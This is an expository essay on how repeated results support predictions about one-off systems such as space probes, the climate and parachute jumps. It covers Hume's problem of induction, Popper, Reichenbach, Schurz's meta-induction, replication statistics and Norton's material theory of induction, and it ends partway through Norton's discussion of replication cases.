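# Predicting One-Off Systems from Repeated Results, and the Limits of Induction

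## One-off systems, repeated results and the steps that connect them

Science and engineering rely on repeated results. A chemist trusts a boiling point once several laboratories have measured the same figure, and an airline trusts an engine model after many engines of that model have run for many thousands of hours. A *one-off system* is a system whose decisive trial, the one whose outcome people care about, nobody can repeat. Predictions about such systems rest mostly on repeated results from elsewhere, such as earlier machines, laboratory measurements, and physical laws that have held up in many tests. Philosophers of science have long asked how well those results support the predictions, and safety engineers face the same question in practice. It also underlies a current dispute over whether developers can show in advance that an AI system more powerful than any yet tested is safe.

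### The basic terms

*Induction* is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. In its simplest form, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, every A observed so far has been B, so the next A will be B. The stock example comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. Bread of a certain appearance has always nourished the people who ate it, so they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. Induction can also lead to a general claim, such as that all bread of this sort nourishes. The general claim is riskier because one bad loaf anywhere makes it false, while the prediction about the next loaf may still come true. For a one-off system, a prediction about the next case is usually enough. But that prediction also goes beyond the evidence, because it assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume thought nobody could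 argue for this assumption without circular reasoning.

*Replication* is repeating an experiment, in the same or an equivalent way, to see whether the result recurs. A *reproducible result* is one that does recur when somebody repeats the experiment or trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* notes that people who call a study "replicable" may mean only that its methods are clear enough for someone else to repeat it, or that whoever repeats it will get the same result. If a carefully documented study got its result by chance, it is replicable only in the first sense.

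The philosopher Branden Fitelson (2026) follows a narrower usage in his lecture slides, *What is a Replication?* There, "replicability" means consistent results across studies that each collect their own data, and "reproducibility" means getting the same computed results from the same data and code. The textbook chapter *What is a replication* traces that definition of replicability to a 2019 report by the US National Academies. The difference matters for prediction because rerunning a program on an old data file can expose a mistake in the analysis but adds no new case to the record.

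Evidence *confirms* a claim if it raises the probability of the claim without proving it. In symbols, evidence E confirms hypothesis H when P(H | E) > P(H), that is, when H is more probable given E than it was before. The increase may be tiny. *Verification* is the stronger standard: it means showing that the claim is true. A finite record can verify a general claim only if the claim covers a finite list of things that somebody could check one by one. The philosopher of science Karl Popper illustrated the point with a pair of statements in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934. One was that no human being now alive is taller than, say, eight feet. The other was that the energy of a harmonic oscillator (roughly, anything that swings or vibrates about a resting point) never falls below a certain amount. In principle somebody could measure every living person.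 Nobody can measure every oscillator at every place and time. For this reason Popper described a theory that passes its tests as "corroborated" and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, never as verified. (He did not mean that such a theory had become more probable, so his corroboration is not the same thing as confirmation.)

A claim about a one-off system, such as "This probe will land safely," can concern a single event. The landing then verifies the claim, but by that time the prediction is no longer useful. Before the landing, engineers can have confirmation but not verification. Even a strict deduction from physical laws is only as secure as the laws and measurements it relies on.

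### Why a trial may happen only once

In some cases only one such system exists, and the Earth's climate is the clearest example. Climatologists can study the Earth's past, draw on some information about other planets, and run computer models as often as they like. But each run is a trial of the model rather than of the Earth, which nobody can warm, restore to its earlier state and warm again.

A custom-built space probe is different because its builders could make another, although they could not repeat the same flight. The duplicate would leave on another date and follow another path, with components from other production batches, and its operators would have learned from the original. The exact conditions never recur, but many of their elements do. For example, the same type of valve may have worked on dozens of earlier craft.

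Some trials can be repeated only as long as they go well. Someone who jumps from an aircraft with one parachute and no reserve may land safely five hundred times in much the same conditions, but the first failure ends the series, and the jumper can't learn from it. Other jumpers may learn from the failure, but nobody could learn from one that killed everyone.

A system can be one-off for more than one of these reasons. There is only one climate, and some changes to it might also be impossible to undo. The reasons are still worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. Money can buy a second probe and a flight fairly like the first, but it can't buy a second Earth. A parachutist can carry a reserve, which makes failure survivable and so makes the jump a repeatable trial again.

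### Uniqueness depends on the description

The uniqueness of a one-off system does not by itself prevent records of other things from applying to it. Every event is unique if described fully enough, including every run of the most routine laboratory procedure, so the same argument would rule out predicting one run from earlier ones. The philosopher of science Hans Radder, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, accepts that no reproduction of an experiment is exactly like any other.

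Scientists can repeat an event only under a description that leaves out some of its details. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, an experiment on social conformity, a child has to answer a question in front of other children whom the experimenter has secretly told to give wrong answers. In another version, all the participants are adults. These are different experiments if the description includes age, but the same experiment done twice if it includes only that a participant faces peers who deliberately answer wrongly. In Radder's own example, even experimenters who use different kinds of thermometer can obtain the same boiling point for the same fluid.

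Repetition is as easy to find as uniqueness. In an appendix to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper argued that all the repetitions we experience are approximate, and that similar things are always similar *in certain respects*. With a little ingenuity, he wrote, one can find a point of view from which any finite collection of things is alike. Calling a new system "just another" machine or "completely unprecedented" therefore doesn't establish whether past results apply to it, since each label is true under some description. A probe's arrival at Mars can be described as a spacecraft manoeuvre, a landing, a landing on Mars, or a landing on Mars by this design at this site. Each description has fewer precedents than the one before, and the last has none. Choosing among them is the problem of the *reference class*, the set of past cases whose success rate is used to predict the new one.

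Eclipses show that an event can be unique and still be predictable. The Moon's distance, the track of its shadow and the length of the darkness vary from one eclipse to the next, yet astronomers predict eclipses years ahead and to the second. They can do this because the same laws apply to every eclipse, and only the positions and velocities of the bodies used in the calculation differ.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of Popper's attack on historical prophecy includes his explanation of why eclipse prediction works so well. Scientific predictions are normally conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". An unconditional forecast, such as "there will be an eclipse on this date", comes from combining conditional predictions with the information that their conditions hold. Popper thought this was possible over long periods only for systems that are well isolated,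 stationary and recurrent. The solar system is such a system because vast empty space surrounds it. Human society is not, so being able to predict eclipses gives no reason to expect that we can predict revolutions.

The encyclopedia's version of the argument also relies on the claim that every event in human history is unique. That claim seems to be weak support, since every eclipse is unique in the same sense. Predictability depends on isolation and stability. Popper granted that new tyrannies arise in partly repetitive ways and that a student of history can foresee them to a limited degree. Predictability can also change during a single space mission, even though the mission is equally unique throughout. A probe coasting between planets is almost as isolated as a planet, and navigators can compute its path very accurately. When it enters an atmosphere whose winds nobody has measured, the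 forecast gets much worse.

### Popper on single occurrences

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper argued that a few stray observations that contradict a theory will hardly lead scientists to reject it. They should count it as refuted only when they have found a reproducible effect that contradicts it. His statement that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science" is part of this argument about refutation. Out of context, it looks like a denial that science can deal with one-off systems at all.

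His example of a stray result came from the search for the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The physicist Albert Michelson had found no sign of this motion. Dayton Miller at first found none either, but he obtained a positive result on Mount Wilson in California between 1921 and 1926. Later tests were negative again, and physicists attributed Miller's figures to some unknown source of error.

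Popper's standard is less strict than the sentence sounds. He thought a single family of white ravens in the New York zoo would be enough to refute "all ravens are black", because anyone could go and look at them. He required that other people be able to check a claim, and an event that happens only once can often leave evidence that allows this. Suppose investigators find a cracked seal in the wreckage of a rocket. They can test other seals of the same make in the cold, and if those crack too, they have found a reproducible effect by studying an accident that nobody will repeat.

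So Popper was restricting what scientists may use as evidence. He did not claim that science cannot predict a single occurrence, and the same book explains how to do it. If every thread of a certain structure breaks under any load above one pound, and somebody hangs two pounds on a thread with that structure, that thread will break. The trial is a one-off because it destroys the thread. Yet the prediction is about as safe as predictions get, provided that people have tested enough threads of the same structure.

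Popper allowed such predictions only with that proviso. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, his book against the idea of laws of historical development, he argued that watching one unique process does not help anyone foresee how it will continue (quoted on the blog Farnam Street). However carefully someone studied a single caterpillar, they would have no grounds to expect a butterfly unless they had seen other caterpillars turn into one. A prediction about a one-off system needs support from other cases, or from laws tested on other cases.

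### From the record to the prediction

Repeated results support a prediction about a new case through a series of steps. Writing the steps out helps because in ordinary speech people leave out the ones in between ("these landers work, so this one will"). Suppose a space agency is about to land a new probe on a planet. The figures in this example are invented.

1. There is a record of results. Of 20 earlier attempts to land on the planet, 15 succeeded. The record may be misleading, for instance because some failures went unreported or left nobody to report them.
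2. The agency puts the new case in a class, "attempts to land on this planet". The new landing also belongs to other classes, such as "first flights of a new engine", and their records may point the other way.
3. The agency draws a rate from the record, in this case 15 out of 20, or 75%. Twenty attempts are not many, and a true rate well above or below 75% could easily have produced the same count.
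4. The agency assumes that the rate carries over to the new case. A heavier probe or a rougher landing site may have changed the odds.
5. The agency makes its prediction: a 75% chance of a safe landing. Any mistake in the earlier steps, or in the reasoning that joins them, ends up in this number without leaving a mark on it.

A prediction from physical laws relies on the same steps, even though an astronomer who forecasts an eclipse does not calculate a rate from past eclipses. The record is a very large number of observed motions, on Earth and in the sky. The class is bodies that move under gravity, and their rate of agreement with the law is close to 100% within known limits. The astronomer assumes that the law will hold on the day of the eclipse as it has so far. Using laws helps because the induction then rests on an enormous record and a class that is hard to dispute. For a new machine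 made of thousands of interacting parts, engineers may have laws of that quality for some of the parts but nothing comparable for how the parts behave together.

The weakest step differs between kinds of one-off system. For the parachutist without a reserve, it is the record, because the jumper can consult it only while it contains no failures. For the climate, it is mainly the choice of class, because every other member anyone could propose, whether another planet, a model or an earlier geological age, differs from the present Earth in ways that may matter. The builders of the space probe have good records for many of its components and sensible classes to put them in, but they have to justify the step from components tested separately or on other craft to an assembly that has never flown.

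## Hume's problem of induction and the main replies

The space agency in the landing example assumed that the success rate of past attempts would carry over to the next one. Every prediction from past results relies on a similar assumption, and David Hume argued that nobody can justify it. He published the argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and a shorter version in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Many philosophers have tried to answer him, and a good number have concluded that no answer is possible.

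### Hume's argument

The steps below condense the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

1. Anyone who expects the next loaf to nourish because earlier loaves did is relying on the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which philosophers call the *uniformity principle*.
2. Only two kinds of argument could support the principle: reasoning that does not depend on observation, as in mathematics, and reasoning from experience.
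3. The first kind can establish only what nobody can deny without contradiction. But anyone can deny the uniformity principle without contradiction, since a loaf that looks like all the others and poisons the person who eats it is perfectly conceivable.
4. The second kind already relies on the uniformity principle, because it uses past experience as a guide to other cases. It would therefore be circular.
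5. So there is no argument for the principle, and no chain of reasoning leads from the loaves already eaten to the next one.

Hume thought people expect bread to nourish them because of *custom*, or habit, and he did not want them to stop. People who have often found flame and heat together expect heat when they see a flame, and he thought no argument could produce or prevent that expectation. He even thought this instinct might lead to fewer mistakes than reasoning does. Scholars disagree about whether he meant to call induction unjustified, as most readers have assumed, or only to describe the psychology behind it. Bertrand Russell thought that if the problem had no solution, there was "no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity".

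Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, calls it naive to defend induction by saying that it has worked so far, because it takes induction to get from past success to future success. In *The Impact of Meta-Induction* (2021), the philosopher Gerhard Schurz repeats Wesley Salmon's demonstration that an argument of the same form, with an equally true premise, supports *counter-induction*, which means expecting the opposite of what has happened so far. The predictions of people who practise counter-induction have mostly failed, so by their own rule they should expect their predictions to succeed from now on.

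Some philosophers accept the circle anyway. They point out that nobody can justify deduction without using deduction either. David Papineau conceded that the inductive argument for induction is "not supposed to do very much". It only checks that our beliefs fit together. That is a fair defence of a modest claim, but the parallel with deduction is weak. As Schurz argues, we can hardly conceive of a world in which logic fails, while worlds in which induction fails are easy to describe. Suppose that a series of events runs failure, success, failure, success, and so on for ever. One person predicts success whenever successes make up at least half of the record, and failure otherwise. That person is wrong every time, and someone who always predicts the opposite is right every time. (A cleverer inductivist would notice the alternation, but for any fixed rule there is some other sequence that defeats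 it.)

### No free lunch

Step 3 seems to leave a gap. Logic can't guarantee that the next loaf will nourish, but perhaps it can show that the loaf *probably* will. The philosopher Roger White has suggested that induction fails only if events are arranged in a very specific way. If so, someone who spreads belief evenly over all the possibilities could reasonably expect induction to work. The main obstacle to this idea is the set of *no-free-lunch theorems* that the computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s.

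For example, a machine has passed three tests and has two more to come. Those two can turn out in four ways, and we give each way a probability of 1/4. An inductivist predicts that the machine will pass both, and a counter-inductivist predicts that it will fail both.

| Next two tests | Inductivist's correct predictions | Counter-inductivist's correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| success, success | 2 | 0 |
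| success, failure | 1 | 1 |
| failure, success | 1 | 1 |
| failure, failure | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

If all sixteen possible sequences of four results are equally probable before testing, three successes do not make a fourth more likely. They eliminate fourteen sequences and leave two, four successes in a row or three successes and then a failure. Those two are still equally probable, so the chance of a fourth success is 1/2, and any method of predicting the fourth result is right half the time on average. The chance would still be 1/2 after a thousand successes if all longer sequences were equally probable too. Wolpert's theorems generalise this result. They show that with equal weight on every possible sequence, no learning method does better than guessing, on average, on unseen cases.

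But the result depends on the weighting. Suppose we instead give equal weight to each possible *number* of successes in four tests, from zero to four, so that each number gets 1/5. Only one sequence contains four successes, so it gets the whole 1/5. Four sequences contain three successes and share their 1/5 equally, so the one that ends in failure gets 1/20. After three successes, a fourth is therefore four times as probable as a failure, so its probability is 4/5. Both weightings look even-handed, and we can't choose between them by logic alone. Anyone who learns from a record gave some sequences more weight than others before seeing it.

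Computer scientists work with this limitation all the time. A learning program is effective only if its designers build in some assumptions about its subject, which they call an *inductive bias*. Mathematicians can then prove how well the program will do if those assumptions hold. Colin Howson took a similar view of induction as a whole. He thought it was sound reasoning given suitable premises, but the premises had to include something about the world that logic could not supply. (John Norton goes further and holds that every induction depends on facts about its own subject matter.)

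### Appeals to laws and to the meaning of "reasonable"

David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster have argued for versions of the view that science avoids Hume's problem by predicting from laws. If a coin keeps landing heads, a bias in the coin becomes a better explanation than chance. Similarly, they say, the best explanation of a regularity in nature is a law, and the law covers future cases as well as past ones.

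But a law that held only up to today would fit every observation so far equally well. Foster replied that a law restricted to one period would be more mysterious than one that always holds. Even if he is right, that seems to make the restricted law less likely to be true only if we already expect nature to be uniform. Hume's argument applies even to forecasts of eclipses.

P. F. Strawson thought the demand for a justification of induction was confused. He said being reasonable means believing things in proportion to the evidence, so asking whether induction in general is reasonable is like asking whether the legal system as a whole is legal. Someone who relies on a prediction, such as a parachutist, can accept this and still want to know whether predictions that are reasonable in Strawson's sense will come true. Strawson treated that as a separate question of fact.

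### Popper's attempt to do without induction

Popper accepted Hume's conclusion but denied that it threatened science. On his account, scientists put forward bold conjectures, deduce predictions from them, and reject the conjectures whose predictions fail, without extrapolating from observations. If a theory entails that a thread will break under a certain load, and the thread holds, the theory is false. That inference is a deduction, so Hume's argument does not affect it.

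Salmon objected to Popper that practical decisions need more than deduction. Suppose two theories about a parachute design have both survived five hundred jumps. According to one, the design opens reliably, and according to the other, it opens reliably for the first five hundred jumps and then fails. The theories contradict each other about the next jump, and Popper's deductions give the jumper no reason to prefer either, but the jumper has to rely on one of them.

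Popper ranked unrefuted theories by how well tests had corroborated them, so he could have ranked the first theory higher. But a jumper who relies on that ranking is still using induction, because they assume that a theory's survival in past tests is a guide to the next jump.

Refutation does not help the jumper much either. A refuted theory is false as a universal claim, but it may still be right about the next case. Physicists have known for a century that Newton's mechanics is not strictly true, yet engineers still plan space flights with it. They rely on its past accuracy in the conditions they care about.

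### Reichenbach's pragmatic defence

Hans Reichenbach also thought Hume's argument was unanswerable. He looked for a reason to use induction even though nobody can show that it will succeed, which is weaker than a justification in Hume's sense. He compared someone using induction to a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else can.

When m out of n observed cases have some feature, Reichenbach's rule is to posit that the long-run proportion will be close to m/n, and to correct the figure as more cases come in. If the proportion settles towards a fixed value, its *limit*, as the series goes on, the rule's estimates must eventually get close to that limit and stay close. If the proportion never settles, there is no limit for any method to find. Reichenbach therefore argued that people have nothing to lose by following the rule.

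This guarantee is valid but weak, because many other rules share it. In the landing example, 15 of 20 attempts succeeded, so Reichenbach's rule gives 75%. A rival rule that subtracts 10/n from the observed proportion gives 25% when n = 20. Since 10/n shrinks towards zero as n grows, both rules lead to the same limit. Reichenbach preferred his own rule because it was easier to handle and, he thought, carried the smallest risk. The guarantee also sets no number of cases after which either rule's estimate must be close to the limit. After any finite number of cases, the observed proportion can still be as far from the limit as possible. For example, a thousand successes could be the start of a series whose long-run success rate is zero.

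The claim that there is nothing to lose also depends on the stakes. Reichenbach argued that a man who wants to fish in an unexplored part of the sea is better off casting his net than not trying. Marc Lange pointed out that this assumes the man loses nothing by casting it. A parachutist without a reserve could die if the prediction that the parachute will open is wrong, and can choose to stay in the aircraft. A trial that happens only once also has no long run in which to correct the error.

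Reichenbach also considered a clairvoyant who predicted events better than any scientist. He replied that people would still need induction to judge from the clairvoyant's record whether the clairvoyant was reliable. But checking the record only allows an inductivist to recognise a better method, and does not show that the inductivist can predict equally well.

### Schurz's meta-induction

Schurz starts from this point and proposes *meta-induction*, which applies induction to the track records of prediction methods rather than to events themselves. A meta-inductivist who wants to predict tomorrow's weather looks at how well meteorologists, computer models and astrologers have predicted the weather so far, and bases her forecast on theirs.

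The simplest way to do this is to copy whichever method has the best record, but this can fail badly. In one computer simulation, Schurz tested a cautious version of this strategy against four "deceivers", methods that predicted wrongly exactly when they were being copied. The strategy's success rate fell towards zero, while the deceivers averaged 3/4. Something similar can happen in a stock market bubble, when a forecast of high returns draws in so many investors that the price crashes.

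A weighted average avoids the trap. In each round, every available method yields a prediction between 0 and 1, and so does the meta-inductivist. They all receive a score from 0 to 1 according to how close they came to what happened, and the average score so far is the success rate. The meta-inductivist's prediction for the next round is an average of the other predictions, in which each method has the weight

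w = exp(η × n × (the method's success rate − her own)), with η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1)),

where n is the number of rounds so far and m is the number of methods. A method that keeps outscoring her gains weight, while one that keeps falling behind soon counts for almost nothing. Using results from machine learning by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, Schurz proved a limit on how far she can fall behind. After n rounds,

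best method's success rate − her success rate ≤ 1.78 × √(ln m / n).

This shortfall is called the *regret*. The theorem requires a finite set of methods whose predictions and records she can see, and a scoring rule that never penalises a weighted average of two predictions more than the same weighted average of their penalties. It assumes nothing about the events, which may be random, chaotic or chosen by an adversary.

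With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, the meta-inductivist's average score can fall below the best method's by at most 1.78 × √(ln 10 / 1,000), or about 0.085. So if the best method has averaged 0.90, the meta-inductivist has averaged at least 0.81. Schurz's article has 0.0023 for this example, which is ln 10 / 1,000 without the square root or the factor of 1.78.

The bound is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because it compares the meta-inductivist only with the other methods in the same world. If those methods all do badly, she may too. The web post *A Meta-Inductive Approach to Hume's Problem of Induction* reproduces Schurz's earlier conclusion that his justification "does not show that meta-induction must be successful". The justification is a reason to prefer meta-induction to its available rivals.

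The theorem alone also gives no reason to prefer science to astrology, so Schurz adds the observation that methods which extrapolate from past events have so far predicted much better than methods which do not. Given that record, meta-induction favours continuing to extrapolate. He holds that this argument is not circular, because the theorem is mathematical and the track record is observed.

Sterkenburg accepts that the theorem supports following meta-induction but doubts that this support extends so easily to ordinary induction. He thinks it supports ordinary induction at most for the next prediction, and only if ordinary induction has outperformed its rivals by so much that it has nearly all the weight. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, responds with a version of meta-induction that is meant to cover general claims as well. Support for the next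 prediction would be enough for a one-off system, but the theorem guarantees very little about any single prediction, as the figures for ten methods show.

| Rounds | Bound on average shortfall | Bound on total shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0.085 | 85 |
| 10,000 | 0.027 | 270 |

Scores run from 0 to 1, so the meta-inductivist can fall behind the best method by at most 1 per round, and the bound for a single round excludes nothing. With ten methods, it excludes something only after eight rounds. The bound on her average shortfall then shrinks, but the bound on her total shortfall keeps growing. After 1,000 rounds she may trail by as much as 85 points, equivalent to being completely wrong 85 times when the best method was completely right. The theorem does not determine in which rounds she loses those points. A completely wrong prediction about a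 crewed landing would lower her average by 0.001, the same as a completely wrong forecast of rain. Such a guarantee could be acceptable to an insurer with thousands of similar policies, but not to a parachutist without a reserve.

An objection from 2022 is that comparing methods requires people to agree on how well each has done, and they often disagree in just the cases where someone disputes induction. People who believe in prophecy, for example, think it has succeeded on rare but important occasions, and they use ordinary induction the rest of the time. The track record consists largely of testimony, since nobody alive remembers most of the past, and some of that testimony describes miracles. A sceptic who discards a report of a man rising from the dead because the dead do not rise has used induction to edit the record that was supposed to support induction. A believer who keeps the report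 can apply meta-induction and conclude that prophecy deserves some weight.

Defenders of meta-induction can reply that a report should count only if several independent witnesses made it. That would exclude most miracle stories without assuming they are false. It does not fully answer the objection, because our confidence in independent witnesses also comes from experience. But the objection matters little when all sides accept the same record of results, as they might for rocket launches that several countries track by radar. It is more serious when only a system's operator knows how often the system has nearly failed.

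### The sunrise and the machine nobody has built

Hume's argument applies regardless of how many cases someone has observed, how closely they resemble the next one, or whether anyone can repeat the trial. It applies equally to the loaf, to "the sun will rise tomorrow", and to "this reactor, of a type nobody has built, will not melt down". Because it counts equally against these predictions, it gives no reason to trust one more than another.

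Someone who rejects a safety forecast for a new reactor because nobody can justify induction should therefore be just as doubtful about the sunrise. The reactor's builders can't use Hume's argument to defend a poor forecast either. Every prediction goes beyond the evidence, but that doesn't make theirs as good as an astronomer's. To explain why the sunrise is the safer prediction, we have to grant that records can be a guide to new cases. We can then point out that the sun has risen on every recorded morning, the same laws have passed tests throughout the solar system, and nobody knows of anything that will change overnight. The reactor's builders would have to show how much comparable evidence they have.

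## What repeating an experiment adds to the evidence

Most scientists would rather rely on a result that several laboratories have reproduced than on one that a single laboratory has obtained once. Repeating an experiment removes some reasons for doubting its result but does not affect others.

### Chance, local mistakes and fraud

Researchers usually call a result *statistically significant* if chance alone would produce one at least as striking no more than 5% of the time. So about one in twenty trials of a drug that does nothing will seem to show an effect. Two independent trials of such a drug will both seem to show an effect in only about one in 400 pairs. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) quotes the statistician Ronald Fisher, who wrote in 1925 that scientists who repeat important experiments are really studying "the population of possibilities" rather than the individual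 result.

Repetition can also expose a local mistake. The philosopher of science John Norton points out in *Replicability of Experiment* (2015) that what a repetition tests depends on what the experimenters change. If they change nothing and get the same result, a random slip is probably not the explanation. If a different operator gets the same result, the original operator's habits can't be the whole explanation, and the same reasoning applies to different materials and laboratories.

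Repeating an experiment in an independent laboratory also gives some protection against fraud, which a dishonest researcher's own repetitions do not, because the independent staff have no reason to invent the same data. *Toward a theory of scientific discovery and reproducibility* (Baumgaertner, Buzbas and colleagues, 2019) counts 58 retracted papers by the social psychologist Diederik Stapel, who had made up data.

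Many published results fail to replicate. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported on its repetitions of 100 psychology studies. Statistically significant effects appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repetitions, and the effects in the repetitions were on average about half as large. Other projects have reported replication rates of 61% and 85%. These rates are hard to compare because, as *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) explains, researchers have no single criterion for when a result has replicated, and the rate depends heavily on the criterion they choose.

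### Errors that every repetition shares

If every laboratory uses the same faulty instrument, they may all get the same wrong answer. As an invented example, suppose a scientist assigns a probability of 50% to a real effect, 45% to no effect, and 5% to no effect combined with an instrument fault that looks like one. Suppose also that a real effect or the fault always produces a positive result, and that without either, chance produces one 5% of the time. One positive result raises the probability of a real effect to 87%, and a second raises it to almost 91%. A thousand more would leave it at 91%, because the fault would produce them just as reliably as a real effect. The probability of the fault also rises, from 5% to 9%, because the repetitions have ruled out chance.

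Changing the method adds more evidence than repeating the same one. In the early twentieth century the physicist Jean Perrin showed that about a dozen different ways of measuring Avogadro's number, which gives the size of atoms, led to roughly the same value, an agreement that no single faulty instrument could explain.

A related difficulty arises when a result depends on the details of the setup. Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, suppose that each way of setting up an experiment has its own rate of success. They write μ for the average rate across all the acceptable setups and ρ for how much the rates differ, from 0 (not at all) to 1. If researchers repeat the experiment m times in one setup and use their success rate to estimate μ, the variance of the estimate is

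μ(1 − μ) × [1/m + ρ(m − 1)/m].

As m grows, this shrinks towards μ(1 − μ)ρ. With μ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1, for example, the typical error (the standard deviation) is 17 percentage points after 10 repetitions and 13 after 1,000, and it cannot fall below 12.6. After 1,000 repetitions, the researchers know almost exactly how often the experiment works in their own setup, but they have learned much less about how often it works in anybody else's.

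Each laboratory tends to use its own setup and report a single success or failure. Each additional laboratory then makes the estimate of the average success rate more precise, but the data contain no information about ρ. An 80% success rate could mean that the experiment works 80% of the time in every setup, or that it always works in 80% of setups and never in the rest. In the second case, anyone planning to use a new setup would want to know what the failing ones have in common.

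### A model in which false results reproduce

*Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (Devezer, Nardin and colleagues, 2019) uses a simulated scientific community to study how reproducibility relates to truth. The simulated scientists try to find out which of 14 equations describes how a quantity depends on up to three factors. One equation is true, and the simulation uses it to generate data. At any time, one of the 14 is the consensus. At each step, a randomly chosen scientist proposes an equation and compares it with the consensus on fresh data. The equation that scores better, after a penalty for complexity, becomes the consensus.

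The scientists differ only in how they choose which equation to propose. Theory testers add or remove one factor from the consensus. Mavericks pick any of the 14 equations at random. Boundary testers add interactions between factors, to see whether the consensus holds under more conditions. Replicators repeat the previous comparison with new data, and the result counts as reproduced if the same equation wins. None of the scientists cheat, make measurement errors or act to protect their careers.

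The team ran 100 simulations of 11,000 steps for each combination of five populations, three true equations, three levels of noise and two scoring methods. Baumgaertner and colleagues, presenting the same research, give these medians:

| Dominant type of scientist | Time with the true equation as consensus | Reproducibility rate | Steps to reach the true equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicators | 23.9% | 89.9% | 820.5 |
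| Theory testers | 30.6% | 93.1% | 403.5 |
| Mavericks | 40.1% | 90.3% | 16 |
| Boundary testers | 0.3% | 100% | 1,592.5 |
| All four equally common | 26.0% | 90.2% | 29 |

The boundary testers' results were perfectly reproducible but almost never true. They kept comparing false, overly complicated equations that were very different from one another, so the same false equation came out best each time. Across all the simulations, the correlation between reproducibility and time spent on the true equation was practically zero (−0.02).

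Devezer and colleagues explain the mechanism with a simpler case, in which there are three possible theories and scientists only ever test the two false ones against each other. The one closer to the truth will usually win, and that result will be reproducible, but scientists won't discover the true theory because they never test it.

The simulation proves that even among honest scientists, a result's reproducibility can fail to indicate whether it is true, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens. Its scientists have no memory, so a single comparison can overturn a consensus that has survived hundreds. Its replicators also monitor the process without adding to the evidence for either equation. As expected, true results do reproduce under ordinary conditions, when the true theory is among those tested, the signal is detectable and the method is reliable.

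### Norton's material theory of induction

The boundary testers' record is a bad guide because of how they choose what to test, and nobody could discover that by counting their successful repetitions. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues that something similar is true of every induction, and that no count of cases supports a wider conclusion without help from facts about the subject. He compares two inferences:

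- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do.

Chemists routinely publish the melting point of an element after measuring a few samples, but nobody should do that for wax, even though both inferences have the form "some A's are B's, so all A's are B's". John Stuart Mill thought that anyone who could explain such differences would have solved the problem of induction.

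Norton's explanation comes from chemistry. Samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton says "generally" because a few elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points. The uniformity of elements is a *background fact*, a fact about the subject matter that makes it reasonable to extend a result from some cases to others. It also determines how strong the inference is.

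Norton argues that we cannot repair the general rule by restricting it to uniform kinds of thing, because without mentioning particular facts about bismuth and wax, we can only define "uniform" as "such that the rule works". The philosopher Nelson Goodman had already found a similar difficulty. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same rule supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which conflict about emeralds not examined by that date. W. V. Quine suggested that the rule applies only to natural kinds, which include green things but not grue ones. Norton answers that scientists use their current theories to find out which kinds are natural, so the rule still needs facts that it does not contain.

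According to Norton, any universal principle of induction faces the same dilemma. Mill's principle was that the course of nature is uniform. But nature is uniform only in some respects, and a principle that lists those respects becomes a collection of particular facts. Norton sums up his alternative in the slogan "All induction is local."

He also applies this to more sophisticated methods. Scientists often draw the simplest curve through their data, but which curve counts as simple depends on the subject. They try exponential curves for growth and sine waves for cycles, even when a polynomial would fit just as well. Bayesians represent degrees of belief as probabilities and use a formula to update them on new evidence. To calculate how far a white swan confirms "all swans are white", they must first judge how probable a white swan would be if some swans were not white, which requires knowledge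 of swans.

Norton also rejects the Bayesian reply that the formula is universal and only its inputs are local. His example is the steady-state theory of the universe, in which hydrogen atoms appear at random anywhere in infinite space. If every equal volume has the same positive probability, the total is infinite, but the usual rules of probability require it to be 1. This case is awkward for those rules, but it seems remote from most predictions people have to make. For those predictions, the two sides mainly disagree about whether to call the formula or the facts the source of the support.

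Norton's theory has a practical advantage in either case. Nobody can say how reliable it is in general to infer "all" from "some", but chemists can investigate whether the samples of an element are alike. If they are, very few samples are enough to generalize from. Marie Curie had only one sample of radium chloride when she inferred that all of it would form crystals like those of barium chloride. Mineralogists already knew that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form, and that chemically similar substances tend to have similar crystals.

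### Why Norton rejects a general principle of replication

In his 2015 paper, Norton considers a principle that many scientists would accept, that successful replication is a good sign that a result is genuine and failed replication is a good sign that it is not. To serve as a rule of logic, the principle would have to specify when two experiments count as the same, how much each repetition adds, and how to weigh successes against failures. He doubts that anyone can specify all this in general terms. His main objection is that successful replication is sometimes not a good sign that a result is genuine, and failed replication is sometimes not a good sign that it isn't.

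| | Scientists followed the principle | Scientists set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Successful replication | Bacteria and stomach ulcers | Prayer for the sick |
| Failed replication | Cold fusion | Miller's search for the ether |

In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in patients with gastritis and ulcers, although doctors thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria. The editors of *The Lancet* wanted to publish their main paper but could not find a reviewer who believed it. After another scientist repeated the work in his own laboratory and told the editors, they published the paper unchanged. By 1987 groups around the world had confirmed the finding.

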